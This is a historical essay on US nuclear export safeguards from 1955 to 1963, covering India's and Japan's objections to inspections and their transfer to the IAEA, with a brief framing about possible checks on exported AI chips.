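# Objections by India, Japan and other recipients to US nuclear inspectors, and what they suggest for checks on AI chips

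## How US bilateral safeguards worked, and who was exempt

Nuclear safeguards are the records, reports and inspections that an outside party uses to check that a civil nuclear programme is not supplying a military one. Reactors that burn uranium also make plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. From 1955 the United States exported reactors and nuclear fuel under two-country treaties called agreements for cooperation, which usually gave American officials the right to check how the buyer used them. Recipients such as India and Japan objected to these inspections, and during the 1960s the United States began handing them over to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Advanced AI chips also have civil and military uses, and proposals to check where exported chips are, or who is using them, could meet the same objections.

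US nuclear policy began with secrecy. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would share basic nuclear science but withhold industrial know-how until enforceable safeguards existed, and Congress wrote that position into law in 1946, as Willrich recounts in *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace* (1966). By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had their own bombs, so secrecy had lost much of its value. That year President Eisenhower offered to share civil nuclear technology, partly to win over world opinion, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed exports under bilateral agreements.

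When a reactor deal was signed in 1955, only the supplier could do the inspecting, because the IAEA did not exist until 1957 and had no general safeguards rules until 1961. This stopgap grew large. According to Willrich, at the end of 1964 the United States had 39 civil agreements in force and had distributed nuclear material worth about $117.5 million abroad.

### What a recipient accepted

One volume of the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1956) contains early civil nuclear agreements that the United States signed with nine governments between 15 June and 8 August 1955. Many early recipients wanted only a research reactor, a small reactor for making isotopes and training scientists, and the terms for these reactors were light.

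The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955) shows how light the safeguards on Israel were. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran both the American bomb programme and the civil exports, leased Israel the fuel. Israel could hold about six kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, plus a working margin for fuel that was cooling or in transit. It had to return spent fuel to the Commission unaltered. Israel also promised to keep its own safeguards on the material, record the reactor's power levels and fuel consumption, and report once a year. Commission representatives could, on request, observe the leased material and the operating reactor "from time to time", but they had no stated right to take measurements or review the reactor's design. Brazil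 accepted the same terms that August.

Power reactors, which are built to generate electricity, could produce large amounts of plutonium. Willrich gives the example of the Yankee plant in Massachusetts, which could make more than 100 kilograms a year. By comparison, the IAEA would later exempt the plutonium from any reactor that made less than 100 grams a year. Once the United States began to supply fuel for power reactors, it asked for much more than observation.

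Japan signed a power-reactor agreement with the United States in June 1958. The *Agreement for Cooperation ... Concerning Civil Uses of Atomic Energy* (1958), reproduced in The World and Japan Database, allowed Japan a net 2,700 kilograms of uranium-235 over ten years. In return, the United States acquired rights that began before a reactor was built and continued after the fuel was removed.

The Commission could review the design of any reactor that the United States supplied, and of any reactor that Japan built itself but meant to run on American fuel. The stated aims were to ensure that the reactor was for civil use and that safeguards would work once it was running, since a reactor's layout determines how easily anyone can count its fuel. Once the reactor was running, the Commission could require records and call for reports to account for the material.

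These duties covered both the uranium shipped to Japan and any nuclear material "produced as a result of the use" of American fuel or of an American reactor. Plutonium that formed in American fuel therefore stayed under American safeguards, even where Japan owned it. This rule later became known as pursuit, because the safeguards follow the material into whatever is produced from it, and it went on to cause a great deal of argument.

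The United States chose the inspectors after consulting Japan. They had access to "all places and data necessary to account for" the material and could make independent measurements. Japan could insist that its own officials accompany the inspectors, but it could not veto the choice of inspectors.

The remaining terms covered what Japan could do with the material afterwards. The Commission decided where spent fuel could be reprocessed (chemically treated to separate out the plutonium). It could require Japan to store idle material where the Commission chose, and it had the first option to buy any surplus. Japan guaranteed that it would not use anything from the United States for atomic weapons, for research on them or for "any other military purposes", and that it would not pass anything to a third country without American consent. If Japan broke these terms and did not fix the breach within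 a reasonable time, the United States could end the agreement and demand its goods back.

All of these controls applied only to Japan, which gave guarantees on military use and retransfer but gained no right to inspect American plants. This can be defended on commercial grounds, since the United States was the seller and Japan had asked for the fuel. Even then, the two governments did not treat the arrangement as permanent. They agreed to consult on moving the safeguards to the IAEA, and if the talks failed, either side could terminate the agreement and Japan would return the nuclear material.

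### Who was exempt

Canada signed its civil agreement on 15 June 1955, and no article in it provides for an inspector. In the United Nations volume, its guarantees appear under the same heading as Israel's, "Guaranties Prescribed by the United States Atomic Energy Act of 1954". But Israel had promised to maintain safeguards against misuse, while Canada promised to maintain "security safeguards", by which the parties meant the protection of classified information and material. The same statute therefore led to visits by American officials in Israel and rules on guarding secrets in Canada. The meaning in Israel's agreement became standard. A later US–Japan agreement, in the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's bilingual text, defines safeguards as controls to assure that peaceful nuclear goods do not further any military purpose.

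The pledges were also unequal. Canada guaranteed that it would keep the security rules, not use American material for military purposes, and not retransfer the material without consent. The United States gave Canada the guarantees on security and retransfer, but not the one on military use. Another article explicitly preserved Canada's freedom to sell the products of its reactors to the United States for defence, so the United States could use Canadian plutonium in warheads.

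Canada had reasons not to mind the treaty's unequal rule. It was already selling uranium and plutonium to its ally, the United States, and both governments stated in the preamble that defence needs came first. Whether a weaker party resents such a rule depends on what it wants, and Canada was not looking for a bomb or for a way to embarrass the Americans.

Britain appears to have received much the same treatment. It had tested its own weapon in 1952, and its civil agreement with the United States has the same date as Canada's. Britain and the United States revised that agreement a year later. Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Amendment to Agreement for Co-operation on the Civil Uses of Atomic Energy* (1956) allowed them to swap nuclear material for research and development and to exchange information on reactors for warships, aircraft and other military uses. It added no right for either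 government to inspect the other. These were terms between two nuclear powers, and a country buying its first reactor could not expect to get them.

The third exemption went to the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, which began work in January 1958 with six members: France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Euratom had its own inspectors, and the United States let them check American supplies in the member states in place of its own officials. According to Ozga's doctoral thesis on the history of safeguards, *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (2001), the United States had several motives. It wanted European integration to succeed, wanted to sell reactors in Europe, and hoped that a common programme would keep French and German nuclear rivalry in check.

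Euratom's members were still inspected, but not by outsiders. Euratom's inspectors had access to all places, data and persons, and the Community could enforce an inspection through the European Court of Justice. Plant operators had to hand over their records on demand. The IAEA's rules allowed an exemption for small quantities, but Euratom's did not. On paper, at least, Euratom's controls were tighter than the IAEA's in several respects.

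This unequal treatment caused offence. Ozga reports that Sterling Cole, the American who was the IAEA's first head, complained that Washington sorted nations into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all. Cole had an institutional interest, since his agency might never inspect the reactors under Euratom. But his description fits the treaties, under which Canada and Britain faced no American inspectors, the Euratom countries inspected themselves, and Japan had to admit officials from the US Atomic Energy Commission.

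### The agency that could take over

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation tasked with spreading civil nuclear energy and ensuring that its help does not serve military ends. It has no general power to enter a country, but its statute lets it apply safeguards to a deal between states "at the request of the parties". A supplier and a recipient can therefore jointly ask it to replace the supplier's inspectors. They do this through a three-party contract called a transfer agreement, which the United States later used to hand over its inspections.

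The IAEA published its first general safeguards rules in 1961 as INFCIRC/26 (short for "information circular"). INFCIRC/66 replaced them in 1965, and the agency extended it in 1966 and 1968. Both documents apply to particular items, such as a supplied reactor and the material it produces, rather than to everything nuclear in a country. *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), the extended text of INFCIRC/66, uses tools also found in the Japanese agreement: design review, records, reports and inspections.

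### Two objections and their remedies

Recipients made two distinct objections to these safeguards, often in the same speech. The sovereignty objection was that foreign officials should not have the power to enter and inspect sites on a state's territory. The discrimination objection was that a rule is unfair if it binds some states and exempts others, whoever does the inspecting.

Replacing American inspectors with IAEA inspectors may ease the sovereignty objection. An American inspector in Japan worked for the agency that built American bombs, and he reported to a government whose companies competed in the reactor trade. An IAEA inspector works for a body that the recipient may itself belong to. Under INFCIRC/66, the IAEA may not pass what it learns in one country to another state, apart from limited information that its governing Board needs or that the states concerned agree to publish.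 Its inspectors may not run a plant or give orders to the staff, and the agency must keep inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards require. These rules are concessions to a host government's pride and trade secrets, but a state that objects to any foreign inspector's right of entry will still object to the IAEA's.

The discrimination objection survives the change untouched. Under INFCIRC/66, safeguards apply where a state has received supplies through the agency, where the parties to a deal have asked for them, or where a state volunteers its own facilities. A country that builds its reactors itself and fuels them with its own uranium never has to ask. The great suppliers were in exactly that position, and so the burden fell on those who had to buy. Replace every American inspector with a tactful Swiss one and the imbalance remains. This is why India could attack the IAEA's own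 rules, and not only the American ones. The remedy has to be a rule that binds everyone, which in practice means that the suppliers open their plants too. (Inspecting nobody would also be equal treatment, but it would give up the purpose of safeguards.)

The talks that created Euratom show that a state could hold one of the two objections without the other. Britain took part early on and then withdrew. In Ozga's account, it found the scheme too transparent, since members would have had to share nuclear secrets and patent applications even where these touched on defence. More equal rules would not have resolved this. The Dutch were willing to accept a common system of control but objected to letting France keep a separate military programme outside it, a problem that a different inspector would not have solved.

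Suppliers could also exploit the difference. Willrich notes that until the early 1960s the Soviet Union made a point of asking for no explicit safeguards on its nuclear aid, ostensibly out of respect for the recipient's sovereignty. This policy did not require Moscow to accept equal treatment, since it opened no Soviet plants to outside inspectors.

Japan offers the clearest evidence that the distinction matters in practice. In September 1963 it signed a transfer agreement that replaced American inspectors with IAEA ones. Four years later, Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons opposed a proposal in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations to require IAEA safeguards only for states without such weapons, according to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation in its introduction to the *Agreement Between The United States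 of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

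## India's case against inspecting only the recipients

India led the opposition to safeguards among the recipients, and its objection did not depend on the inspectors being American. From 1954 to 1961 Indian officials complained that every scheme on offer, American or international, inspected the countries that received nuclear help and left the great suppliers alone. Their argument runs as follows:

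1. Safeguards apply only to a state that asks for outside help with nuclear energy.
2. States with nuclear weapons, or with an industry that can build reactors, do not need to ask, so nobody inspects them.
3. Poor countries will need nuclear power to develop, so whoever controls the fuel and the plutonium made from it has a hold over their economies.
4. Safeguards of this kind therefore divide the world into inspected and uninspected states, and help to keep it divided.

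India concluded that safeguards should cover every country. Until that was possible, they should cover very little.

### Control and independence

Nehru, India's prime minister, raised the problem of unequal control before the IAEA existed. In *Atomic energy can be used for peaceful purposes*, a speech to parliament on 10 May 1954, he accepted that the world would eventually have to control nuclear weapons, but doubted that strong speeches would bring about a ban. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN reproduces a passage on Eisenhower's proposal in which he agreed that fissile material needed proper international control, but said the United Nations could not control countries it refused to admit, including some of the biggest. He warned that those countries "may make all the mischief".

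Nehru's complaint here was about membership, most obviously the absence of communist China. India soon objected to who was writing the rules as well. Eight states, including the United States, Britain, Canada and the uranium producers Belgium and South Africa, began drafting the IAEA's Statute without any Asian government. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) records that India's delegate, Krishna Menon, was among those who objected at the United Nations in 1954. India joined an enlarged drafting group of twelve in 1956.

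The physicist Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear programme, wanted it to be as independent as possible. In *Ploughshares and Swords* (2022), Sarkar argues that "freedom of action" was a core element of the programme. Its leaders dealt with several foreign suppliers at once and kept many technical options open. *Safeguards* (British Embassy in Washington, 1959) reports that the Soviet scientist Emelyanov recalled his hosts on a visit to India asking whether developing atomic energy could be consistent with freedom.

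### The Statute conference of 1956

Delegates from 82 states met in New York in September and October 1956 to settle the IAEA's Statute. Safeguards took up about half of the debates, and the main opposition came from India. Few delegates disputed Article XII of the draft, which gave IAEA inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" needed to account for the material. This surprised Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both worked on the American side of the negotiations. India's three reservations were about how much the IAEA would control, and for how long.

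India first wanted each country's agreement with the IAEA to specify which safeguards applied, so that a recipient could negotiate lighter terms than those in the Statute. It never turned this into a formal amendment.

India also wanted recipients to account only for the fissionable material they had received. This would have exempted source material (natural uranium and thorium) and the plutonium that a reactor made. France backed India on source material, and Bechhoefer and Stein record no other supplier doing so.

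The third reservation was about plutonium. Under the draft, the IAEA would control both the reprocessing of spent fuel and the use of the material recovered from it. India objected that this would give the IAEA's Board permanent power to decide which countries could have fissionable material, and that the Board might hold a country back for political or economic reasons that had nothing to do with peace. India, Ceylon, Egypt and Indonesia proposed that states keep their plutonium for peaceful use, under IAEA safeguards.

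The United States replied with the technical argument that plutonium had few peaceful uses in 1956, so countries that kept all of it would build up stocks that were useless for electricity but usable in bombs. Inspectors could not stop a government from seizing such a stock, even if they had counted it.

India and the United States could compromise because India feared the Board's discretion, while the United States feared idle plutonium. India won an amendment that let a state keep, under continuing safeguards, as much by-product material as it could use "for research or in reactors, existing or under construction". The state had to deposit the rest with the IAEA, but could demand its prompt return once it had a use for it.

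In practice the amendment released very little plutonium. Bechhoefer and Stein expected that states would have to deposit most of it, because so few reactors could burn it. The American official Gerard Smith took a similar view in his memorandum *Observations on the IAEA Conference* (National Security Archive, 1956). He thought the IAEA had lost only the power to block a particular peaceful project because it disliked the design. But India had complained about that power, and recipients now had a right where the draft had offered only permission.

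In return, India accepted IAEA control over source material in IAEA projects, even when the country had supplied the uranium itself. It also agreed that this control would follow the material through all later generations of plutonium. But its delegates called this acceptance "probationary", lasting only until East and West agreed on disarmament or it was clear that they would not agree in the foreseeable future. India had therefore reserved the right to reopen the argument if the great powers stayed uninspected.

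India had little chance of getting more at the conference. Any change to the draft needed a two-thirds majority, and Smith noted that no amendment opposed by the United States had passed. An Indian proposal to deny IAEA help to countries with nuclear weapons programmes met with silence.

The Americans largely agreed with India about which countries would escape IAEA controls. Bechhoefer and Stein expected that the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union would probably never ask the IAEA for assistance. Smith added that India itself hoped to do without outside help before long. He thought the IAEA might end up controlling only a few countries that did not want to depend on a big supplier, and that the general acceptance of controls might therefore prove "somewhat illusory".

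Thailand proposed a partial remedy, on grounds of "equality and equity". Its amendment let any state invite IAEA safeguards on its own nuclear activities. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union supported the amendment, but none indicated that it would submit its own programme.

### The draft rules and the Japanese uranium

The Statute listed the IAEA's powers but did not specify how much material would trigger an inspection or how often inspectors would come. Suppliers began to coordinate their answers early. The National Security Archive's *Five-Power Discussions* (1959) records informal talks in London in February and March 1959 between Australia, Canada, South Africa, Britain and the United States about safeguards for their own exports and for IAEA projects. None of the prospective Asian recipients took part.

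The IAEA urgently needed safeguards rules because it had agreed to sell Japan about three tonnes of natural uranium for a reactor before deciding which safeguards would apply. In the IAEA's *The Safeguards* (1959), the Director General asked the Board to approve general rules so that he could tell Japan what to expect. Under the principle that India put to Washington in 1960, a promise of peaceful use would have been enough for this uranium.

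In his draft, the Director General promised that the IAEA would apply safeguards "in a non-discriminatory manner", meaning that it would treat similar kinds of assistance alike, whichever country received them. India objected that the rules did not apply to the United States at all, and refining the inspection schedule could not resolve that objection.

The Board approved a shorter set of principles in September 1959, but the Soviet bloc and neutral countries heavily criticized the detailed procedures in January 1960. A technical committee of seven states, including India, the United States and the Soviet Union, then rewrote the text. On 24 March the United States asked India to support the new version at the Board.

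### India's answer of March 1960

India replied on 28 March, the day before the Board was due to discuss the text, in an aide-memoire (a written statement of a government's position). This is the fullest version of the argument in India's own words, and it is preserved in a despatch in the US State Department's files (1960).

India argued that atomic energy had become a necessity for several countries, and that fissionable material was the "life blood" of their future economies. The proposed system would control only countries that sought the IAEA's aid, which were less industrialised, as their need for aid showed, and would leave the developed nations free. In India's view, countries that had recently escaped colonial rule naturally feared that outside inspection of their power supply, in any form, would cost them their independence. The great powers could show that this fear was groundless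 only by accepting the same system themselves, whether or not they received aid.

The United States and Britain found this hard to rebut and looked for symbolic concessions. Washington considered putting some American facilities under IAEA safeguards, but Philip Farley of the State Department admitted to the British that the offer would have to be modest and that India could attack it for that. Britain considered a reciprocal deal in which it would accept inspection of the plutonium recovered from fuel it had supplied to India, or would set aside an equal amount for peaceful use. It expected India to refuse. Neither government contemplated opening its weapons programme. Their better answer was that waiting for universal control meant having no control in the meantime. Ozga finds that decision-makers believed this. They knew that their compromises weakened the system, but thought an imperfect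 system was better than none.

India then asked for changes that did not depend on the great powers. It wanted no safeguards on hardware, meaning reactors, other installations and their components. It said that manufacturers in several countries had invested heavily and wanted to sell. It also argued that a reactor alone could not give anyone a bomb, since a bomb programme needed a continuous supply of nuclear material and an advanced industry. A country with such an industry could build its own reactors, so safeguards on hardware would burden countries without one.

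Britain rejected this argument when Bhabha made it in person. *Page 44 from FCO 371_149472* (2023), an archive's summary of a British record, reports that Bhabha saw merit in safeguards on fissile material but questioned safeguards on hardware, and that the British representative insisted on both.

India made a similar argument about source material. It said that uranium ore and concentrates were now ordinary goods, and that a buyer should only have to promise to use them peacefully. It also said that some countries were supplying large amounts to others for military purposes without any such controls. This was a fair criticism of Canada, which sold uranium to the United States for defence. India added that many countries had their own deposits and would develop them, even at a higher cost, if the conditions on imports were too onerous.

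Canada's answer was to make safeguards a condition of sale. Smith had reported in 1956 that Canada planned to export uranium only to countries that accepted IAEA controls or similar ones. But Canada did not hold India to this condition for the CIRUS reactor, where it had quietly agreed to let India inspect its own fuel. According to the US State Department's *Safeguards* (1960), an American official told a Canadian diplomat that this arrangement amounted to no safeguards at all.

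The case for the two exemptions looks much weaker when they are taken together. If the supplier may safeguard neither a reactor nor the natural uranium that fuels it, no safeguards would cover the plutonium it produces. India itself reasoned that a country unable to produce fissile material could not produce a weapon, which is a good argument for monitoring the reactors that produce such material. This objection defeats India's claim that safeguards on hardware and source material were redundant, but not its complaint about unequal treatment.

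India would accept a temporary system for special fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium). Small quantities would be exempt, and above that level the IAEA could require accounts and inspections as far as Article XII made them relevant. But India could not accept the proposed system until it was free of discrimination.

At the Board meeting, India abstained, as did Ceylon and three Soviet-bloc members. The US State Department's *Background on IAEA Safeguards Document* (1960) lists sixteen governments that provisionally approved the rules, including Japan, and none that voted against them. Indonesia and the United Arab Republic (the union of Egypt and Syria) did not vote.

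### Macmillan's appeal and Nehru's reply

India was about to invite tenders for a power station of roughly 300 megawatts, the project that led to Tarapur. British companies wanted the contract, especially because Britain had just cut back its own nuclear building programme. The British government had to decide whether to require the companies to insist on safeguards.

At the 1960 Commonwealth Conference, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan personally asked Nehru to accept safeguards on the reactors India bought, and gave him a paper explaining why. Nehru answered with a long memorandum. The British diplomat Viscount Hood described the memorandum to American officials on 12 July 1960, and their notes are in the US State Department's *Atomic Energy Safeguards Problems Raised by Activities of India* (1960).

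According to Hood, Nehru strongly opposed both bilateral and IAEA safeguards, chiefly because he considered them discriminatory and onerous. Otherwise he kept to the position India had taken in March. India would accept a universal system but not safeguards on hardware. It would promise orally to use source material peacefully, and might accept limited safeguards on enriched material. Hood also thought the memorandum showed that India believed safeguards would damage its international prestige. This is a British interpretation of the reply, and Farley agreed that prestige was a large part of India's position.

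The US State Department's undated *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India* stated that the only alternative to American inspection of a power reactor was inspection by the IAEA. Farley told Hood that India found IAEA safeguards even less desirable than bilateral ones. The Americans therefore could not rely on this alternative to resolve India's objection, as they could have if India had simply disliked American officials.

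The American record does not explain why India preferred a bilateral agreement to an IAEA system, but the preference is consistent with India's objection to inspecting only recipients. A bilateral agreement was a bargain between two governments, and India had already obtained generous terms from Canada. An IAEA system would make the division between inspected and uninspected countries a general international rule, endorsed by most of the world's governments.

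India might not need to give way to Britain, because the Soviet Union had said publicly that it would not require safeguards on a power reactor for India. Emelyanov had told the British in 1959, as his personal view, that controls were needed only at plants that separated plutonium or enriched uranium. He said India could probably build a power station without foreign help, so any safeguards would have to be voluntary. The British scientist John Cockcroft, who recorded the conversation, believed that Emelyanov did not know India was planning a separation plant.

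France would not commit itself either. French officials thought it unreasonable to expect them to accept the obligations of the nuclear club without its privileges, according to *Pages 76-77 from FCO 371_149472* (2023), another archive summary of British papers. France, a supplier, was using its own complaint about unequal treatment as a reason not to impose safeguards on India.

British ministers decided to insist on safeguards and told India, the United States, Canada and their own manufacturers. Hood's conversation with the Americans shows how uneasy the ministers were. He said Britain could stand firm, let firms bid without safeguards where politics and trade made it worthwhile, or find something in between. He asked whether insisting on safeguards was merely "a holding operation" if there was no hope of a disarmament agreement. This came close to conceding India's point that inspecting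 only some states could not last. Farley replied that the prospects for a nuclear test ban and for disarmament, "however faint", were a reason to keep the policy, and that a clear majority for the IAEA's rules would put pressure on India.

### The vote in Vienna and the rules of 1961

The United States, Britain and Canada spent the summer of 1960 organising that majority for the IAEA's General Conference, where every member had a vote. The US State Department's *IAEA Safeguards Document to be Considered at IAEA Fourth General Conference* (1960) sets out the plan. Friendly governments would debate the rules as a whole and resist discussion of individual paragraphs. They would then pass a procedural resolution that took note of the rules and returned them to the Board to put into effect. The three governments wanted sponsors from many regions, including some less developed countries.

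American diplomats had prepared reasons why the conference should not vote to approve the rules. They held that the Board was the competent body, that experts had already examined the text at length, and that a vote would let opponents reopen it and cause delay. These were reasonable points about procedure, but avoiding a vote also meant that the members most likely to be inspected could not amend the rules, which gave some fresh support to India's complaint about who had made the system.

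At the conference, India, Afghanistan, Burma, Ceylon and Indonesia proposed a resolution for a largely voluntary system. The resolution failed, and the IAEA issued its rules in 1961 as INFCIRC/26.

The rules had become lighter by then, though not in the way India most wanted. In the 1959 draft, safeguards would lapse once a country's supervised stock fell below one tonne of source material or 100 grams of fissile material. In the text that the Board provisionally approved in 1960, they started at two tonnes of natural uranium, or enriched uranium equivalent to 200 grams of fissile material. That text also exempted reactors below three thermal megawatts if they did not use fuel from the IAEA, up to a total of six megawatts in each country. The United States had wanted at least nominal safeguards on every reactor.

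Pursuit also became narrower. If a country put IAEA-safeguarded fuel into an unsafeguarded reactor, the IAEA would follow the resulting plutonium only if the fuel let the reactor run at more than twice the power it could otherwise reach. The United States had wanted a threshold of one and a half times.

India had asked for exempt quantities and had sat on the drafting committee, so it may have influenced these concessions, but the American summary does not attribute them to any one government. They mattered little for a large power station. In any case, the 1960 text covered only reactors below 100 thermal megawatts, and the IAEA had not yet written its rules for larger ones.

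India won none of its main points. Reactors supplied by the IAEA and natural uranium above the threshold remained under safeguards, and the great powers did not have to open any of their plants to inspection. India later raised the same objection to the NPT, which requires IAEA safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons.

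## Japan's case for safeguards on equal terms

Japan accepted the kind of inspections that India resisted. It signed nuclear agreements with the United States in 1955 and 1958, bought uranium through the IAEA before the agency had any safeguards rules, and in 1963 became the first country to move American safeguards to the IAEA. Japanese objections were to particular terms. Officials disputed how far safeguards should follow plutonium, critics asked what the United States would do with plutonium it bought from Japan, and scientists worried about depending on a single supplier.

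### What the scientists objected to

In 1954 Japan's parliament, the Diet, approved the country's first budget for atomic research. In the same session it passed a resolution supporting international control of atomic energy and a ban on the use of atomic weapons. The Science Council of Japan, which represented the country's researchers, responded that April with the conditions that the research be open, democratically managed and free. The Council also ruled out taking part in another nation's weapons research.

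The Diet wrote these principles into the Atomic Energy Basic Act of December 1955. As the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019) quotes it, the Act limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. It also requires the work to be "performed independently under democratic administration" and the results to be public.

According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), the 1955 agreement with the United States allowed Japan only six kilograms of uranium-235 in leased fuel, and the first two research reactors used all of it. The government then began negotiating a broader agreement that would include power reactors.

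The draft alarmed the Elementary Particle Theory Group (1956), an association of Japanese theoretical physicists. Meeting in Kyoto in October 1956, its members called on the government to sign nothing until the IAEA had started work. They picked out two clauses:

- Japan could not alter the form or content of spent fuel before delivering it to the United States for reprocessing. The physicists said this made free research impossible. (Studying used fuel generally means cutting it open.)
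- If the two governments failed to agree on moving safeguards to the IAEA, either could end the agreement, and Japan would have to return its American nuclear material. The physicists feared that this threat would leave Japan unable to oppose the United States inside the IAEA, where it was about to take a seat on the Board.

In these two complaints, the physicists objected to secrecy, to limits on research and to a "prejudicial" agreement with one country, not to inspectors. They did not mention American officials entering Japanese laboratories, and they looked forward to the IAEA, which would have its own inspectors.

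There is no good evidence that Diet members or newspapers attacked the inspectors either. Silence in the press would prove little, because the media owner Shōriki Matsutarō was a leading promoter of nuclear power, according to *Making Atomic Dreams Real*, a history of the years 1956 to 1958. Some scientists were also under political pressure. Historians who collected American diplomatic files report that both governments worked to exclude left-wing scientists and to curb their influence in the Science Council. Their project summary on KAKEN, a database of Japanese research grants, doesn't include the documents behind this conclusion, but it is still a reason not to assume that the public debate aired every grievance.

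The physicists changed little in the text. "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958) contains both clauses they disliked. But Japan could now send spent fuel to any plant the US Atomic Energy Commission found acceptable, possibly including one in Japan. The two governments signed in June 1958, after the IAEA had opened, but nothing shows that the physicists caused the delay.

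Dependence on the United States also caused delays. At first, each lease of reactor fuel needed its own agreement between the two governments. JAEA reports that this took so long that the governments signed a blanket lease agreement in 1961.

### Later generations of plutonium

The Japanese government had its own dispute with Washington in 1957, over pursuit. Japan might burn American uranium in a reactor, recover the plutonium, and load it into a second reactor with Japanese uranium, producing more plutonium. Under full pursuit, American safeguards would cover this second generation of plutonium and every later one. A few shipments of fuel could eventually bring much of a country's nuclear industry under foreign inspection, even after all the American uranium was gone.

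Japan resisted this demand, arguing that Article XII of the IAEA's Statute did not explicitly require it, according to Ozga, who cites an American memorandum of October 1957. The argument was awkward for Washington, which had promoted its bilateral agreements as based on the Statute. American officials wanted their terms for power reactors to match the IAEA's future terms in substance, so that no country could get a better deal by choosing one over the other.

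Ozga treats the dispute as an early case of an exporter demanding more assurance than a lax international standard required. Japan could also turn to Britain, which sold it a power reactor fuelled with natural uranium and did not require safeguards on the uranium.

The 1958 agreement did not fully settle the matter, because its rule on material produced from American supplies did not mention later generations. Washington could read the rule as covering the whole chain, since the chain began with American fuel. Japan could reply that the second generation came from plutonium it had made itself.

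### Plutonium sold to the United States

Japanese critics also objected that the United States could buy Japan's surplus plutonium, yet the agreement contained no promise to keep it out of military use. President Eisenhower had announced in November 1956 that the United States would use such material only for peaceful purposes, but the critics wanted that promise in the agreement itself.

This was the discrimination objection on a small scale, and it mattered in a country whose scientists had refused to contribute to anyone's bombs.

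The United States quickly gave way. It prepared an amendment that guaranteed peaceful use of the plutonium it bought, raised the amount of plutonium available for Japanese research by 250 grams, and allowed highly enriched fuel for research and testing reactors. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), a record of congressional hearings, dates the amending protocol to 9 October 1958, less than four months after the agreement was signed and, by JAEA's dates, two months before the agreement took effect. Canada's 1955 agreement had no such guarantee of peaceful use.

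The United States gave up little with this concession, since Eisenhower had already made the promise in public, and Japan still had no way to check that the Americans kept it.

Japan was less successful when it asked for a joint programme like Euratom's with the United States. It was especially interested in deferred payment for the first load of fuel and a fuel-cycle guarantee. American officials answered that they had designed the Euratom programme for unique circumstances. At this stage Japan wanted Euratom's financial terms, and it sought similar treatment on inspections only in the late 1960s, during the NPT dispute described in The Japan Times' *U.S. clashed over IAEA inspections in 1960s papers* (2012).

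### Uranium for JRR-3

Japan's third research reactor, JRR-3, was the first the country developed itself. It had a thermal output of ten megawatts and ran on natural uranium, so it did not need enriched fuel from the United States. In 1958 Japan asked the IAEA for about three tonnes of uranium, half the amount the reactor required.

The new agency welcomed the request because it needed a reason to exist. The request also forced the Board to decide what safeguards to attach, which divided governments that accepted IAEA safeguards from those, including India, that opposed them. The Board rejected the first draft, and the parties signed the final agreements on 24 March 1959.

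According to the IAEA's *The Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium* (1959), Canada gave the uranium to the IAEA for free, and the IAEA sold three tonnes of it to Japan at $35.50 a kilogram, or about $106,500 in total. Japan promised not to use the uranium, or any plutonium made from it, for military purposes. Japan also needed the IAEA's written consent to use the uranium in any other project or to send the uranium or plutonium abroad.

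The safeguards were still largely unwritten. The parties agreed that the safeguards in Article XII of the Statute were relevant to the project, and that the Board would settle the details "from time to time" after the Director General had consulted Japan. Japan promised to comply with whatever the Board decided. If Japan disputed a decision, the Board could require it to comply while the dispute continued. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission explained this duty to Japanese readers when it published the draft.

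On paper, this commitment was more open-ended than the one Japan had made to Washington, because the US agreement at least listed the inspectors' powers. But Japan had a seat on the body that would write the rules, and it had no comparable place in the US Atomic Energy Commission. Japan's representative signed the uranium agreement as "Governor from Japan".

The Nuclear Regulation Authority calls this the world's first safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but it was a poor test of how Japan would respond to inspectors over time. In March 1962 the IAEA (1962) told Japan it was cancelling its safeguards against diversion at JRR-3 because the country's uranium stock was below the threshold in the new 1961 rules. The 1963 transfer agreement, which applied the same rules, gave that threshold as ten tonnes of natural uranium. The safeguards had lasted less than three years, and they ended the same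 year the reactor first sustained a chain reaction.

### The transfer agreement of 1963

The IAEA's Board approved the transfer of American safeguards in Japan to the agency in June 1963. According to the IAEA, several governors called it a "break-through", since no other supplier and recipient had made such an agreement. The United States, Japan and the IAEA signed the agreement on 23 September, and it took effect on 1 November.

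In "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963), the IAEA agreed to keep an inventory of the equipment and nuclear material under its safeguards. Section 5 suspended American rights over an item under Article IX of the 1958 agreement only while the item was on that inventory. The other articles stayed in force, so the United States gave up its inspections but kept its commercial and export controls.

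| Power over American supplies in Japan | Under the 1958 agreement | For listed items from November 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing reactor designs | United States | IAEA |
| Requiring records and reports | United States | IAEA, from both governments |
| Inspecting sites | United States | IAEA |
| Ordering idle material into storage | United States | Suspended, with no equivalent in the transfer agreement |
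| Responding to a breach | United States could end the agreement and demand its goods back | IAEA Board could call for the return of the goods |
| Approving the place of reprocessing | United States | United States |
| First option on surplus plutonium | United States | United States |
| Approving transfers to other countries | United States | United States |

New American shipments joined the inventory unless the IAEA said within 30 days that it could not safeguard them. The transfer covered only items for which the IAEA had established procedures. The IAEA's 1961 rules did not cover reactors of 100 thermal megawatts or more, so American inspectors would have kept their rights over any such reactor until the parties adopted broader rules.

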